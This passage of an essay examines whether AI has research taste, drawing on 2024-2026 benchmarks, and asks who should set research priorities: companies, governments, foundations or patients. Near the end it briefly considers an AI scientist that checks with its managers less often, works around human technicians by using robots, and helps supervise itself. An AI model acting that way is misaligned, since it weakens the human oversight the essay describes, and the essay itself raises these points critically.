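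Wolf's experience shows that a person can be good at exams without being good at research, but it doesn't show that the same must be true of an AI. His account of breakthroughs is also incomplete, because most people who reject the textbooks are wrong. A program could deny every assumption in a physics textbook in turn, which would be bold but useless. The hard part is knowing which assumption to doubt. That takes judgement as well as courage, and more intelligence might well improve that judgement.

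Wolf also uses CRISPR as an example, with the same dates as Amodei, but he takes it to show the value of questioning what is known. CRISPR is a poor match for Copernicus, because Doudna and Charpentier didn't have to believe that everyone was wrong about bacteria. They saw that a known mechanism could do another job, which is closer to the connection-making that Amodei describes.

Wolf wrote that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems, but he had expected AI to produce elegant proofs and said that they wouldn't count. He said the same of "move 37", a surprising and much admired move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. He considered it a straight-A student's answer to a question that the rules of Go had already set, and thought that an achievement at Einstein's level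 would be more like inventing Go.

Few scientists meet that standard, and many cures may not require anyone to. Semafor's technology newsletter describes a new generation of drugs, soon to reach the market, that came from brute-force analysis of huge datasets rather than elegant hypotheses. Even if Wolf is right that there will be no revolutions, many of the cures on Amodei's list could still arrive as better answers to old questions. He calls everything apart from the breakthroughs "mostly noise", but a drug that works probably matters to patients whether or not it came from a breakthrough.

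Amodei and Wolf are also discussing different systems. Amodei asks what would follow from an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate, while Wolf doubts that current training leads to one. To find out, Wolf suggests testing whether a model can generate the questions that led to a discovery too recent to be in its training data.

### What makes a question interesting?

Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist who once led a research team at OpenAI, has a different explanation for the afterthoughts. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), he and Joel Lehman argue that the steps towards a great discovery usually don't resemble it. The engineers who developed vacuum tubes weren't trying to build computers, and anyone in the nineteenth century who had set out to build a computer would probably have ignored the tubes. So Stanley and Lehman advise researchers to worry less about distant goals and to follow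 what is interesting, roughly meaning what is new and seems likely to lead to further possibilities.

Stanley came to this view through Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. He once bred a picture of a car without setting out to, starting from an alien's face whose eyes became the wheels.

If Stanley is right, training an AI to have taste will be difficult, since training usually needs a score and interest is hard to turn into one. A score for novelty alone would reward nonsense. Stanley's view also poses a problem for Amodei's hopes of directing AI at particular diseases, because it implies that the steps towards a cure for Alzheimer's may lie in unrelated work. But his evidence consists largely of striking cases, and there are counterexamples, such as the campaign to eradicate smallpox, which reached its distant goal.

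### Ideas before and after the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) directly compared research ideas from AI and from people. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write up one idea each. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. A third set consisted of 49 AI ideas that one of the experimenters had picked by hand. A program rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from. The agent's ideas averaged 5.6 for novelty and the human ideas 4.8, but the overall scores hardly differed.

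The human writers' ideas were fairly ordinary by their own standards. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed it in the top 43 percent of their past ideas. The experiment also didn't test the choice of problem, because Si and colleagues fixed seven topics in advance so that people's and models' different topic preferences wouldn't affect the scores.

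In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran a second experiment to test whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers; 19 of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the results blind. The table gives the ideas' average scores, out of 10, before and after the researchers carried them out.

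| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas lost their lead on every measure. The human ideas came out slightly ahead, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The fall of the AI's ideas is much clearer, and it means they had looked better than they were.

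Reviewers were poor at spotting this in advance. On most measures, an idea's score before the work only weakly predicted its score afterwards, and among the AI's ideas the more exciting ones tended to do worse. In the first experiment, reviewers of the same ideas agreed on which were good 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. If experienced researchers can barely agree on which ideas are promising, then either few of them have much taste or taste explains less of scientific success than Amodei thinks. But an exceptional researcher might disagree with everybody and still be right.

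Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so we can't infer much from these results about what AI can do today. But they do show that high marks for an untested idea are weak evidence of good research taste.

### Tests of current models

In 2026 several groups built tests of research taste for newer models. The models do best when somebody else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The system under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while another AI wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one chip. Twenty-four human experts also took part, at least two to a problem, and the best expert attempt at each problem served as the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' scores with less than half the computing time (the experts used 2.3 times as much,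 with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.4), and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as theirs.

This is quick progress on directing the work, the second of the five decisions. The ratio for the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also labelled 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. This is not clear support for Wolf, because the human experts had none either, and people don't often invent something new in 40 hours of computing.

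In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) let six AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, choose their own research questions. Each model read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments per paper and ranked them. A separate AI then ran every experiment, whatever its rank. AI reviewers judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new, and 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Only 5 percent opened a new direction.

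The models were worse at choosing among their own ideas. Their top-ranked experiment was the most valuable more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the one the model wrote down first. AI systems did all the judging, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

The experiments also overlapped a lot. For one paper, the four larger models, working alone and in teams, all listed the same check first. In the 2024 study, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the AI agent produced per topic were distinct. This is a problem for the plan to succeed by trying millions of things, since a million copies of one model may mostly try the same few. One proposed remedy is to have AI challenge AI. In *Artificial Iconoclasts*, Siegler responded to Wolf by suggesting that AI might need a foil. Kanke's teams each had a critic, and their proposals were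 not measurably better on average. But the critic had only one round, and its job was to check whether experiments were valid and feasible, not to challenge received ideas.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, came closer to the test Wolf had proposed. They gave six models the literature of four fields of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with what human researchers in the same fields published from January to August 2026. Human papers share few ideas even with one another, so the study used their rate of overlap as the benchmark. The AI proposals overlapped with human papers at 18 percent of that rate. They often addressed the same problems as the human papers but rarely took the same concrete approaches. Increasing the number of AI agents up to 17-fold didn't close the gap.

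A low score on this test could mean that the AI's ideas are poor or that they are original. Copernicus would have scored badly in 1543, because few astronomers were about to publish anything similar. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals without knowing which came from AI, and the proposals that matched no human paper got the lowest marks. This suggests that those proposals were more likely weak than overlooked, although experiments by Si and colleagues give some reason to distrust marks given to ideas before they are tested.

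Models also have trouble judging ideas that others have written. In *TASTE*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. The human figure is inflated because the test kept only pairs on which the judges felt confident after discussing their disagreements. Before the discussion, researchers agreed 53 percent of the time. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), 14 models chose correctly between two possible directions for a research project about 51 percent of the time, which is close to chance. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from conference submissions and tested models on them.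 As Kanke notes, models strongly lean towards approving such proposals.

These results count against the idea that taste comes with intelligence. In Baig and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the most capable models on other tasks. In Zhong and colleagues' test, models from 2025 matched more human ideas than newer models did. Experimental design, by contrast, improves quickly as models become more capable.

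One likely reason is feedback. On the problems set by Jaffe and Sherburn, a model could usually learn within ten minutes how well it had done. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5 fell from roughly the experts' efficiency to about half of it. The experts had known the method, and with so few problems the drop could be chance. In biology, it may take ten years to learn whether a question was fruitful. A virtual scientist that ran its own laboratory for long enough might learn taste from the results, as people do, but it would also have to wait for the experiments.

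AI companies don't seem to rely on their systems to choose research questions yet. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment by METR, which evaluates AI models. The assessment covered four leading developers and found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

### Do AI tools narrow science?

Nearly all of these tests concern computing. The best evidence from the natural sciences is about scientists who use AI as a tool. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, accepted by *Nature*) analyses 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify papers that used AI, and found about 311,000, 0.75 percent of the total. They then placed the papers in a mathematical space where similar topics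 lie close together, and measured how widely a sample of papers spread across it.

Samples of papers that used AI covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics than samples of other papers. The pattern held in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of their subfields. Yet scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and led their first project more than a year earlier. So a scientist may have good reason to use AI even if science as a whole covers fewer topics when everyone does.

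A difference of less than 5 percent between two groups of papers is modest. It doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much, since more than 99 percent of the papers didn't use AI. The likely cause is that scientists chose topics with enough data for AI tools to work. The amount of available data was related to where they used AI, but funding priorities and a topic's earlier impact had almost nothing to do with it.

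Amodei could fairly reply that most of the AI in these papers only analyses data that people have collected, whereas his virtual biologist would produce the missing data itself. That should weaken the pull towards data-rich topics, but it may not remove it, because collecting new data takes time and money, and a topic with plenty of data would still give quicker results. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in the first papers to use language models, but they call those results preliminary.

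### If an AI had perfect taste

Future models may do much better on all of these tests. Suppose one could correctly predict that work on hair loss would yield a discovery within two years and that work on sleeping sickness would take six. A laboratory still wouldn't know whether treating sleeping sickness is worth the four extra years. Asking which question is more interesting in Stanley's sense wouldn't help either, because a question can open up a whole field without anyone having much reason to want the answers.

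Some tests of research taste could lead AIs to choose worse questions. In a version of *IdeaTaste* for medicine, an AI that proposed work on a neglected disease would lose marks, since few human papers would match its proposal. An AI trained to do well on that test would learn to neglect the disease, as human researchers do.

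## Who has a claim to set priorities once research is cheap?

People rank research problems because a scientist who studies one disease can't study another at the same time. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that can each work on an unrelated task. A reader might conclude that the question of priorities will go away, since work on sleeping sickness would take nothing from work on hair loss if there were enough researchers for both.

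This is nearly right for some research. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, point out that AI has started to contribute new knowledge in parts of mathematics, where nobody has to collect data to verify a breakthrough. Computing power would still be limited, since a chip searching for a proof can't also search for a malaria drug, but companies can build more chips. In medicine, Mahajan and Trefethen expect many remaining breakthroughs to require more observations of the world as well as more intelligence. They work on science grants at the OpenAI Foundation and say there is considerably more data worth collecting than any one funder can support.

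Even simple experiments become expensive in large numbers. Asimov Press puts the price of made-to-order DNA at about 10 cents a letter and notes that it stopped falling around 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids takes 3,000 letters, so the DNA for one design costs about $300. If each of a million AI copies proposed one such protein, the DNA alone would cost about $300 million, and someone would still have to put it into cells and test the resulting proteins.

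Volunteers for drug trials are harder to get than DNA. Suppose 5,000 people in a country have a rare kidney disease and one in ten is willing to join a trial. Those 500 volunteers are enough for two trials of 250. If human researchers have found four promising drugs, half of them can be tested, but if an AI has found 40, only one in 20 can. Cheap research leaves more drugs waiting for trials, so the decision about which to test first matters more.

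Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, said that a finished drug candidate takes about twelve years to reach approval, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. He said AI could sharply cut the time spent on information and operations, roughly 40 percent of the total, but not the time needed for animal tests, cell models and human trials. Reaching approval would then take seven or eight years. He also hopes the share of candidates that succeed will double from 8 to 16 percent, which would make each trial more valuable without adding volunteers.

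Amodei expects AI to ease these shortages eventually, but his limiting factors would still apply for much of the five to ten years his forecast covers. People would rank fewer ideas at the start of research and more drugs that are ready to enter the clinic, a stage where regulators' time is also short.

### One trial and two cures

Suppose one trial slot is free and two cures are ready for it. Either would give each of its patients one extra year of healthy life.

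| | The $50,000 cure | The $20 cure |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1 million | 50 million |
| What each patient can pay | $50,000 | $20 |
| Possible revenue | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| Healthy years gained | 1 million | 50 million |

A company that wants revenue should test the $50,000 cure, which earns 50 times as much, while anyone who wants the most health should test the $20 cure, which does 50 times as much good. A smarter AI wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because both sides accept every number in the table.

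The company has a serious argument that $50 billion would pay for a lot of research, perhaps including a later trial of the $20 cure. But this only works if the company spends the money that way and if money can buy another trial slot. If the shortage is of volunteers or regulators, the other patients have to wait. If a tenth of them die in the meantime, that is 5 million people, compared with 100,000 if the smaller group waits instead and dies at the same rate.

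The $20 reflects how little these patients earn, and they may want another year of life as much as anybody does. This weakens another argument the company might make, that prices show what people value.

Outside donors can subsidize the less lucrative cure, in which case they, rather than the company, decide which cure takes priority. To make the two cures equally lucrative, donors would have to add $49 billion, or $980 for each of the 50 million patients. That is cheap for a healthy year, for which England's health service long treated £20,000 to £30,000 as a reasonable price. Several governments and the Gates Foundation tried something similar in 2009, when they promised $1.5 billion to companies that would supply pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries.

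Counting healthy years isn't a neutral method either. Suppose the $20 cure gave each patient only eight extra days. Its total would be about 1.1 million years, still slightly more than the other cure's. Yet many people would rather give a full year to a million patients than eight days to 50 million. Others would favor the 50 million because they are poor and have had less of everything else. Reasonable people could take either side, so whoever does the counting needs some right to decide how to count.

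### Which discovery comes first

The order of research projects can matter even if all of them eventually get done. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. They imagine the last hundred years compressed into ten, and discuss which preparations people could leave for later. Scientists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. At ten times the speed, the world would have had about eight months between the two.

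Some discoveries are much safer if others come first. A vaccine needs trials in people, which take years, but the design for a more dangerous virus may need only a computer and a small laboratory. Suppose the design takes one year and the vaccine takes five. If work on both starts today, people will be unprotected for four years. Starting the vaccine work four years before the virus research would close the gap without losing either discovery. So priorities still matter here, even when research is abundant. If nobody chooses an order, results that depend mostly on thinking will arrive before defences that need slow trials.

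The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies speed up protective technologies and hold back dangerous ones. This is often difficult, because the same study of how a virus spreads may help both a vaccine maker and an attacker, and because holding a technology back works only if rivals do too. Speeding up a defence is easier, as nobody else has to agree to it. The OpenAI Foundation has begun to do this by funding work on detecting and preventing biological threats, whether natural or made with AI.

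### The owner's claim

Somebody therefore has to set priorities, and an AI company could claim the right because it bought the chips and trained the model, just as a factory owner chooses what the factory makes. That gives it a fair claim to direct the AI's thinking, but thinking is the part of research that stops being scarce. The company doesn't own the trial volunteers, the regulator's time or much of the data. For example, IFP, a think tank that studies science policy, notes that a US government laboratory began the collection of protein structures on which Google DeepMind later trained AlphaFold. The more a project depends on things the public provides, the less owning the AI justifies letting the company direct it.

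Three well-known theories of who should direct science predate this kind of AI. They base the right on something other than ownership.

### Bernal's plan

J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and communist, wanted science to follow a plan. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), he argued that research in capitalist countries was underfunded and badly organized, and that too much of it served war and profit. He thought scientists should survey what people needed, such as food and health, and direct research towards it. Because nobody could foresee every discovery, he wanted the plan to be flexible and leave room for basic research. He would probably have tested the $20 cure, since it meets the greater need.

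The strongest objection to planning is that everyone has to follow the planner's mistakes. The Soviet Union gave the agronomist Trofim Lysenko power over its biology and in 1948 suppressed genetics in his favour. Bernal, who admired the Soviet Union, defended Lysenko. Planning has worked better when the goal was clear and a promising method already existed. During the Second World War, for instance, the US government organized drug companies to mass-produce penicillin.

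An AI company could plan research far more thoroughly than Bernal's scientists could. One instruction from its managers could move a million copies of a model to a new problem, and none would resign or quietly carry on with the old one. But Bernal valued planning because he wanted science to serve human needs, while a company can plan just as centrally for revenue. Mistakes would also be harder to correct, because obedient copies would include no dissenters unless someone arranged for them. By contrast, some Soviet geneticists kept working under the protection of physicists, and biologists abroad ignored Lysenko.

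### Polanyi's republic

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, spent years opposing plans like Bernal's. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compares scientists to people assembling a very large jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a share of the pieces and works alone, they will get almost nowhere. A director can't tell them all what to do either, because nobody knows the next step until someone has taken the previous one. They do best by working in sight of each other, so that when one fits a piece, the others can look for the next steps it makes possible.

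Scientists achieve this by publishing. Each can also judge work in neighbouring fields, and since these neighbourhoods overlap, similar standards hold across science even though no one can judge all of it. On this view, scientists should choose the problems because only they can see which piece might fit next. Polanyi thought the wish to steer science towards social benefits was generous but nonsensical. He recalls that in January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on BBC radio about practical uses of relativity, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. The example is odd, because the bomb came from one of the largest planned research projects in history.

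Polanyi's theory doesn't account well for patients' needs. He wants scientists to judge work by its soundness, originality and value to science, and research on a disease that kills millions of people can score poorly on all three. He expected practical benefits to come as unpredictable by-products. That is plausible for basic research, but much less so for the two cures, where the researchers already know what each drug does and how many people need it.

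AI copies might be very good at Polanyi's jigsaw, since each could read every result as soon as it appeared. But his method depends on helpers who choose their own pieces and have different ideas about where to look. Kanke found that copies of one model tend to propose the same experiments, and their owner could move them all to one corner of the puzzle or keep the finished parts secret. So Polanyi's argument for free researchers supports giving AI tools to many independent scientists who publish what they find, and gives little support to a company that owns its researchers.

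Polanyi's argument might also support letting the AI choose. If an AI became the best judge of what to research next, his reason for trusting scientists would become a reason for trusting the AI, at least in basic research. Current models are still too poor at this for the problem to be urgent.

### Kitcher's well-ordered science

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that the public has the claim to set research priorities, provided it is well informed. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he imagines a discussion between people who represent the different points of view in a society. They start with their own preferences and revise them after scientists explain what various lines of research could achieve and after hearing one another's needs. Disinterested experts estimate how likely each line is to succeed. The representatives then agree on how to divide the resources, or vote if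 they can't agree. Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" if its agenda matches the outcome of this ideal discussion.

Kitcher opposes direct public votes on research projects. He calls this "vulgar democracy" and worries that uninformed voters would neglect research whose value is hard to see. His representatives would probably choose the $20 cure in the original example, but they might decide either way in the version with eight extra days. This seems right, because people would first have to hear from both groups of patients.

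However, nobody ever holds the ideal discussion. A minister, a foundation or a company can sincerely believe that informed people would have chosen its list, and no observation would prove that belief wrong. In later work, Kitcher suggested that scientists could tutor small groups of ordinary citizens, who would then advise on research. That would be better than guessing, though whoever picked and briefed the citizens would have a lot of influence.

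Kitcher's theory needs the least change when AI systems do the research. It bases the claim to set priorities on having to live with the results, and people will have to live with them whoever makes the discoveries. An AI could replace the experts in estimating what each project might achieve. But if its owner stood to earn $50 billion from one answer and $1 billion from the other, the representatives would need some way to check that the estimate was honest.

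### The Genesis Mission

The US government's Genesis Mission looks more like Bernal's programme than the others do, although he would probably have disliked its goals. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons and 17 national laboratories, leads it.

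The Department of Energy chose the problems itself and published them as 26 challenges in February 2026 (Nuclear News, *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*, 2026). Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the Genesis Mission, had previewed them at a national laboratory a few days earlier (Zhang, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*, 2026). The department's fact sheet, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026), lists the priorities behind them as energy dominance, discovery science and national security.

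The list is in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*. Nine of the 26 titles contain the word "nuclear", and none names a disease. The entry on biotechnology is mainly about biofuels, biochemicals and other products, and mentions health only among the areas that could benefit. Every entry includes a justification, but for manufacturing, fusion and nuclear clean-up it is largely that the department already has laboratories, data and computers for the work. This is a good reason to think that the department can do the work, but it doesn't show that the work should come first.

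IFP found that the department had drawn most of the challenges from existing projects at its laboratories. It advised the department to pick fewer than 26, with outcomes that Congress could measure, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project had only one goal. By July 2026, the list had instead grown to 33 challenges, and 20 federal agencies had joined with more than $5 billion between them, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The agencies include the Department of Health and Human Services, so medicine may get more attention. The new challenges include scaling up biological discoveries and designing weapons components faster.

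Scientists have more say at the next stage, when they compete with ideas for solving the problems officials have set. The department offered $293 million for projects on the original challenges and judged proposals on criteria including scientific merit, technical feasibility and cost-effectiveness, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements* reports that it received more than 5,000 proposals. In July it accepted 278, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. In October, ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* reported a further 12 large awards, on subjects from fusion to the study of RNA for hardier crops.

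The public's main influence is through Congress, which controls the money. The president asked for $1.2 billion for a new office that would support the mission. When IFP wrote about it, the House of Representatives had signalled that it wouldn't provide the extra money, and the Senate was still deliberating. Congress's control of the budget gives voters power over the size of the programme but only an imprecise way to change its contents. IFP also expects members of Congress to resist a shorter list if their own states would lose out, a motive that has little to do with which problems matter most.

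The government can also decide whose AI takes part. Anthropic was among the first industry collaborators. But in March 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, FedScoop found that the mission's website no longer listed the company.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26 percent of the company, a stake worth around $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That month the Foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, including early spending from a previous $25 billion pledge for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the problems AI brings. The Foundation set no time frame for the $25 billion, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*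 (2026).

The Foundation's chair, Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, announced three areas for its work on disease:

- Alzheimer's disease, beginning with how it develops, how to detect it and how to fit treatments to individual patients
- public data that researchers anywhere can use
- diseases that kill or burden many people and don't get enough funding.

The last of these would include the $20 cure, which a foundation can choose because it doesn't need revenue from patients. Taylor gives reasons for each area, such as how hard Alzheimer's is for families, but describes no procedure for comparing diseases. He put Jacob Trefethen in charge of the programme. Trefethen had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at another funder, Coefficient Giving. For the underfunded diseases, Taylor planned to start with a workshop of AI researchers and disease experts.

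Trefethen's team has since explained more about how it chooses. In September 2026 the Foundation announced more than $125 million in grants for data, and Mahajan and Trefethen described the kinds they prefer. They look for data that are scarce, measure something directly, or are "connected", meaning that they follow biology across several steps. One grant will pay for collecting the files of failed drug programmes, which companies usually keep private, so that others can learn from them. These criteria are mostly about which data would be fruitful, but publishing them lets researchers argue with them, and useful data could help with diseases that the Foundation never considered.

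The public has had a small role. In 2025, OpenAI set up a temporary commission that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta. According to WTOP News, the commission's nonbinding advice included consulting communities extensively about how AI affects them when deciding on grants. The OpenAI Foundation later held an open call for community organizations and gave $40.5 million to 208 of them. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, it has committed another $50 million for 2026. These groups can propose work in their own communities, but they don't get a vote on whether Alzheimer's should come first.

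### Anthropic's credits and drug programmes

Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives researchers free use of its Claude models. When Anthropic launched the programme in May 2025, the company linked to *Machines of Loving Grace* and expressed particular interest in drug discovery for the diseases with the largest global burden and in raising farm output. Applicants propose their own projects on topics that Anthropic considers "high priority". Each month the company assesses the proposals for scientific merit, potential impact, feasibility and the risk of helping someone make a biological weapon or do other harm. Winners get up to $20,000 in credits over six months. The public has no part in the selection, and under the official rules Anthropic chooses the winners "in its sole discretion" and its decisions are final.

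In October 2026 Anthropic announced 20 partners, including foundations and research institutions, and wrote that "the field is setting the questions" (*AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions*, 2026). This is partly true. Scientists think of the questions, but Anthropic decides which ones get credits. Its influence is limited, since a rejected applicant can still buy access to Claude, and $20,000 is far less than a clinical trial costs. It also moved closer to Polanyi's model in August, when it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026), because a subscriber can presumably change questions without asking anyone.

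Anthropic has more control over its own drug research. In the summer of 2026 it announced early-stage programmes for neglected diseases. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, defined these as diseases that interest drug companies less because treatments would be less profitable. He said Anthropic can pursue them because it is a public-benefit company, which is allowed to balance profit against the public good (WTOP News, *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool, plans its own studies*, 2026). Anthropic also funds others' research on rare diseases (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena*, 2026).

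Anthropic had no need to choose the $20 cure, and it deserves credit for choosing something like it. Outsiders can't yet judge how well it chose, because a spokesman told WTOP News that it was too early to give specifics. Anthropic also has other reasons for the work. Kauderer-Abrams said that running drug programmes would help the company build better tools for the whole industry, and CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* reported in November that experts see lucrative opportunities in this market. A disease that is useful for testing the software might therefore come before one that affects more people. The programmes also stop before human trials, so someone else will have to find the volunteers and money for those, and may rank the drugs differently.

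### How patients rank research questions

None of these three programmes has a published procedure in which patients rank the research. A British organization, the James Lind Alliance, has run one since 2004. It takes its name from a naval surgeon who compared treatments for scurvy in 1747. The Alliance sets up partnerships, usually on one condition or area of care, and each works roughly like this:

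1. A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians agrees on the scope.
2. An open survey asks people who have the condition, and people who look after them, what they want research to answer.
3. The organizers combine similar questions and remove any that existing research has already answered.
4. A second survey reduces the rest to a shortlist.
5. At a workshop, patients, carers and clinicians discuss the shortlist and agree on a top ten.

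Researchers may help with the process, but drug companies and researchers who don't treat patients have no vote. The resulting priorities differ a good deal from the research that is otherwise done. Sally Crowe and colleagues (2015), in *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research*, compared the priorities of 14 partnerships with trials registered in Britain. Drugs made up 18 percent of the treatments in the partnerships' questions, 37 percent of those in non-commercial trials and 86 percent of those in commercial trials. Patients and clinicians asked more often about things like education and physical and psychological therapies. The comparison shows that experts can't simply assume they know what patients want, though it doesn't prove that the companies were wrong to test so many drugs.

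For example, a dementia partnership's top question was how care can best keep people with dementia independent. The OpenAI Foundation's Alzheimer's programme starts with the course of the disease, its detection and its treatment. Both priorities are sensible, and a cure would do more for independence than any kind of care. But people who have dementia today may not live to see a cure, and they had a vote only in the partnership's decision.

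The method deals mostly with treatment and care, so it wouldn't have prompted anyone to study the bacterial immune system that led to CRISPR. Funders also don't have to follow the top ten. More importantly, a partnership on one condition can't choose between malaria and Alzheimer's, or between the two cures. If malaria patients and Alzheimer's patients met to choose, each group would have an obvious reason to vote for its own disease. People with neither disease would have to take part as well, after hearing from both groups, which is close to what Kitcher describes.

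Speed is less of an obstacle. A partnership typically takes a year or more, but a trial can occupy its slot for several years, so patients and the public could finish ranking candidates for the next trial before the current one ends.

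## Does the virtual scientist take orders or give them?

Patients, officials or company managers can rank diseases, but the ranking matters only if researchers follow it. When the researcher is an AI, that depends largely on whether it takes instructions or gives them, and in *Machines of Loving Grace* it does both.

### An employee with graduate students

In his definition of powerful AI, Amodei compares the system to "a smart employee" who asks for clarification when necessary. In the biology chapter, the system tells people which experiments to run, "as a Principal Investigator would to their graduate students".

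A virtual scientist could both take orders and give them, as the head of a laboratory at a drug company does. A manager might ask the AI for a malaria drug, and the AI might then pick the protein to target and tell a technician to grow the parasites.

It is less clear how much the people above would decide. Someone who hires a human scientist can leave a lot unsaid, because the scientist has a rough idea of what the employer would object to and will ask about the rest. Amodei's system also asks, but it judges when asking is necessary. If an AI works 100 times as fast as a person, waiting a day for its manager's answer means losing 100 days' worth of human work, so a company that pays for speed has a reason to train it to ask less often.

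The people who work under the AI might have some power. Graduate students argue with their supervisors, and occasionally they refuse to do an experiment or report a supervisor for fraud. Supervisors have to put up with this because the work doesn't get done without the students. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei makes a similar point about dictatorships, which need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He fears drone armies that a handful of people could operate alone, with too few "fingers on the button". Laboratory technicians could refuse an AI's orders too, but an AI that used robots could do without their cooperation.

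Amodei also wants AI to "perform, direct, and improve upon" nearly everything biologists do. But biologists assess grant applications, review each other's papers and serve on ethics boards, so an AI that took over all of this would be helping to supervise itself. Amodei probably didn't mean that, because his examples are designing experiments, running them and inventing new methods, but he doesn't say where the AI's job would end.

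### Who is above the principal investigator?

A human principal investigator answers to several institutions. A funder pays for a particular project and can turn down the next one. An ethics board has to approve experiments on people before they start, and a university or company can dismiss a scientist who ignores the board.

Amodei hardly mentions funders in his 2024 essay, except when he complains that the scientific community often fails to support promising work. In his account, the law and the AI's own values take the place of an ethics board. He notes that many things are impossible without breaking laws, harming people or messing up society, and adds that "an aligned AI would not want to do these things".

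A conscience is worth having in a human or AI scientist, but universities don't accept good character as a substitute for the board's approval. American rules require at least one member of a board for human research to have no other connection with the institution. Amodei's argument also relies heavily on his assumption that the AI is aligned, because he leaves the case of an AI that isn't to discussions of risk.

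The definition leaves open who acts as the employer and assigns the tasks, but Amodei partly answers this in his January essay. Individuals and organizations all over the world could "rent" one or more AI geniuses, and the company that trained the AI would limit what they could ask for. Anthropic already limits requests related to biological weapons. It trains Claude on a constitution, a document of values and principles that includes a few absolute prohibitions, and it runs a second program to detect and block dangerous answers. For some models, that program makes up close to 5 percent of the running cost.

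So a drug company that rented a virtual biologist would be like a funder, while the AI company would be both the employer and the ethics board. Universities also host their own ethics boards, but those boards include a member from outside the university, and Amodei's account has no equivalent.

### A country of mercenaries

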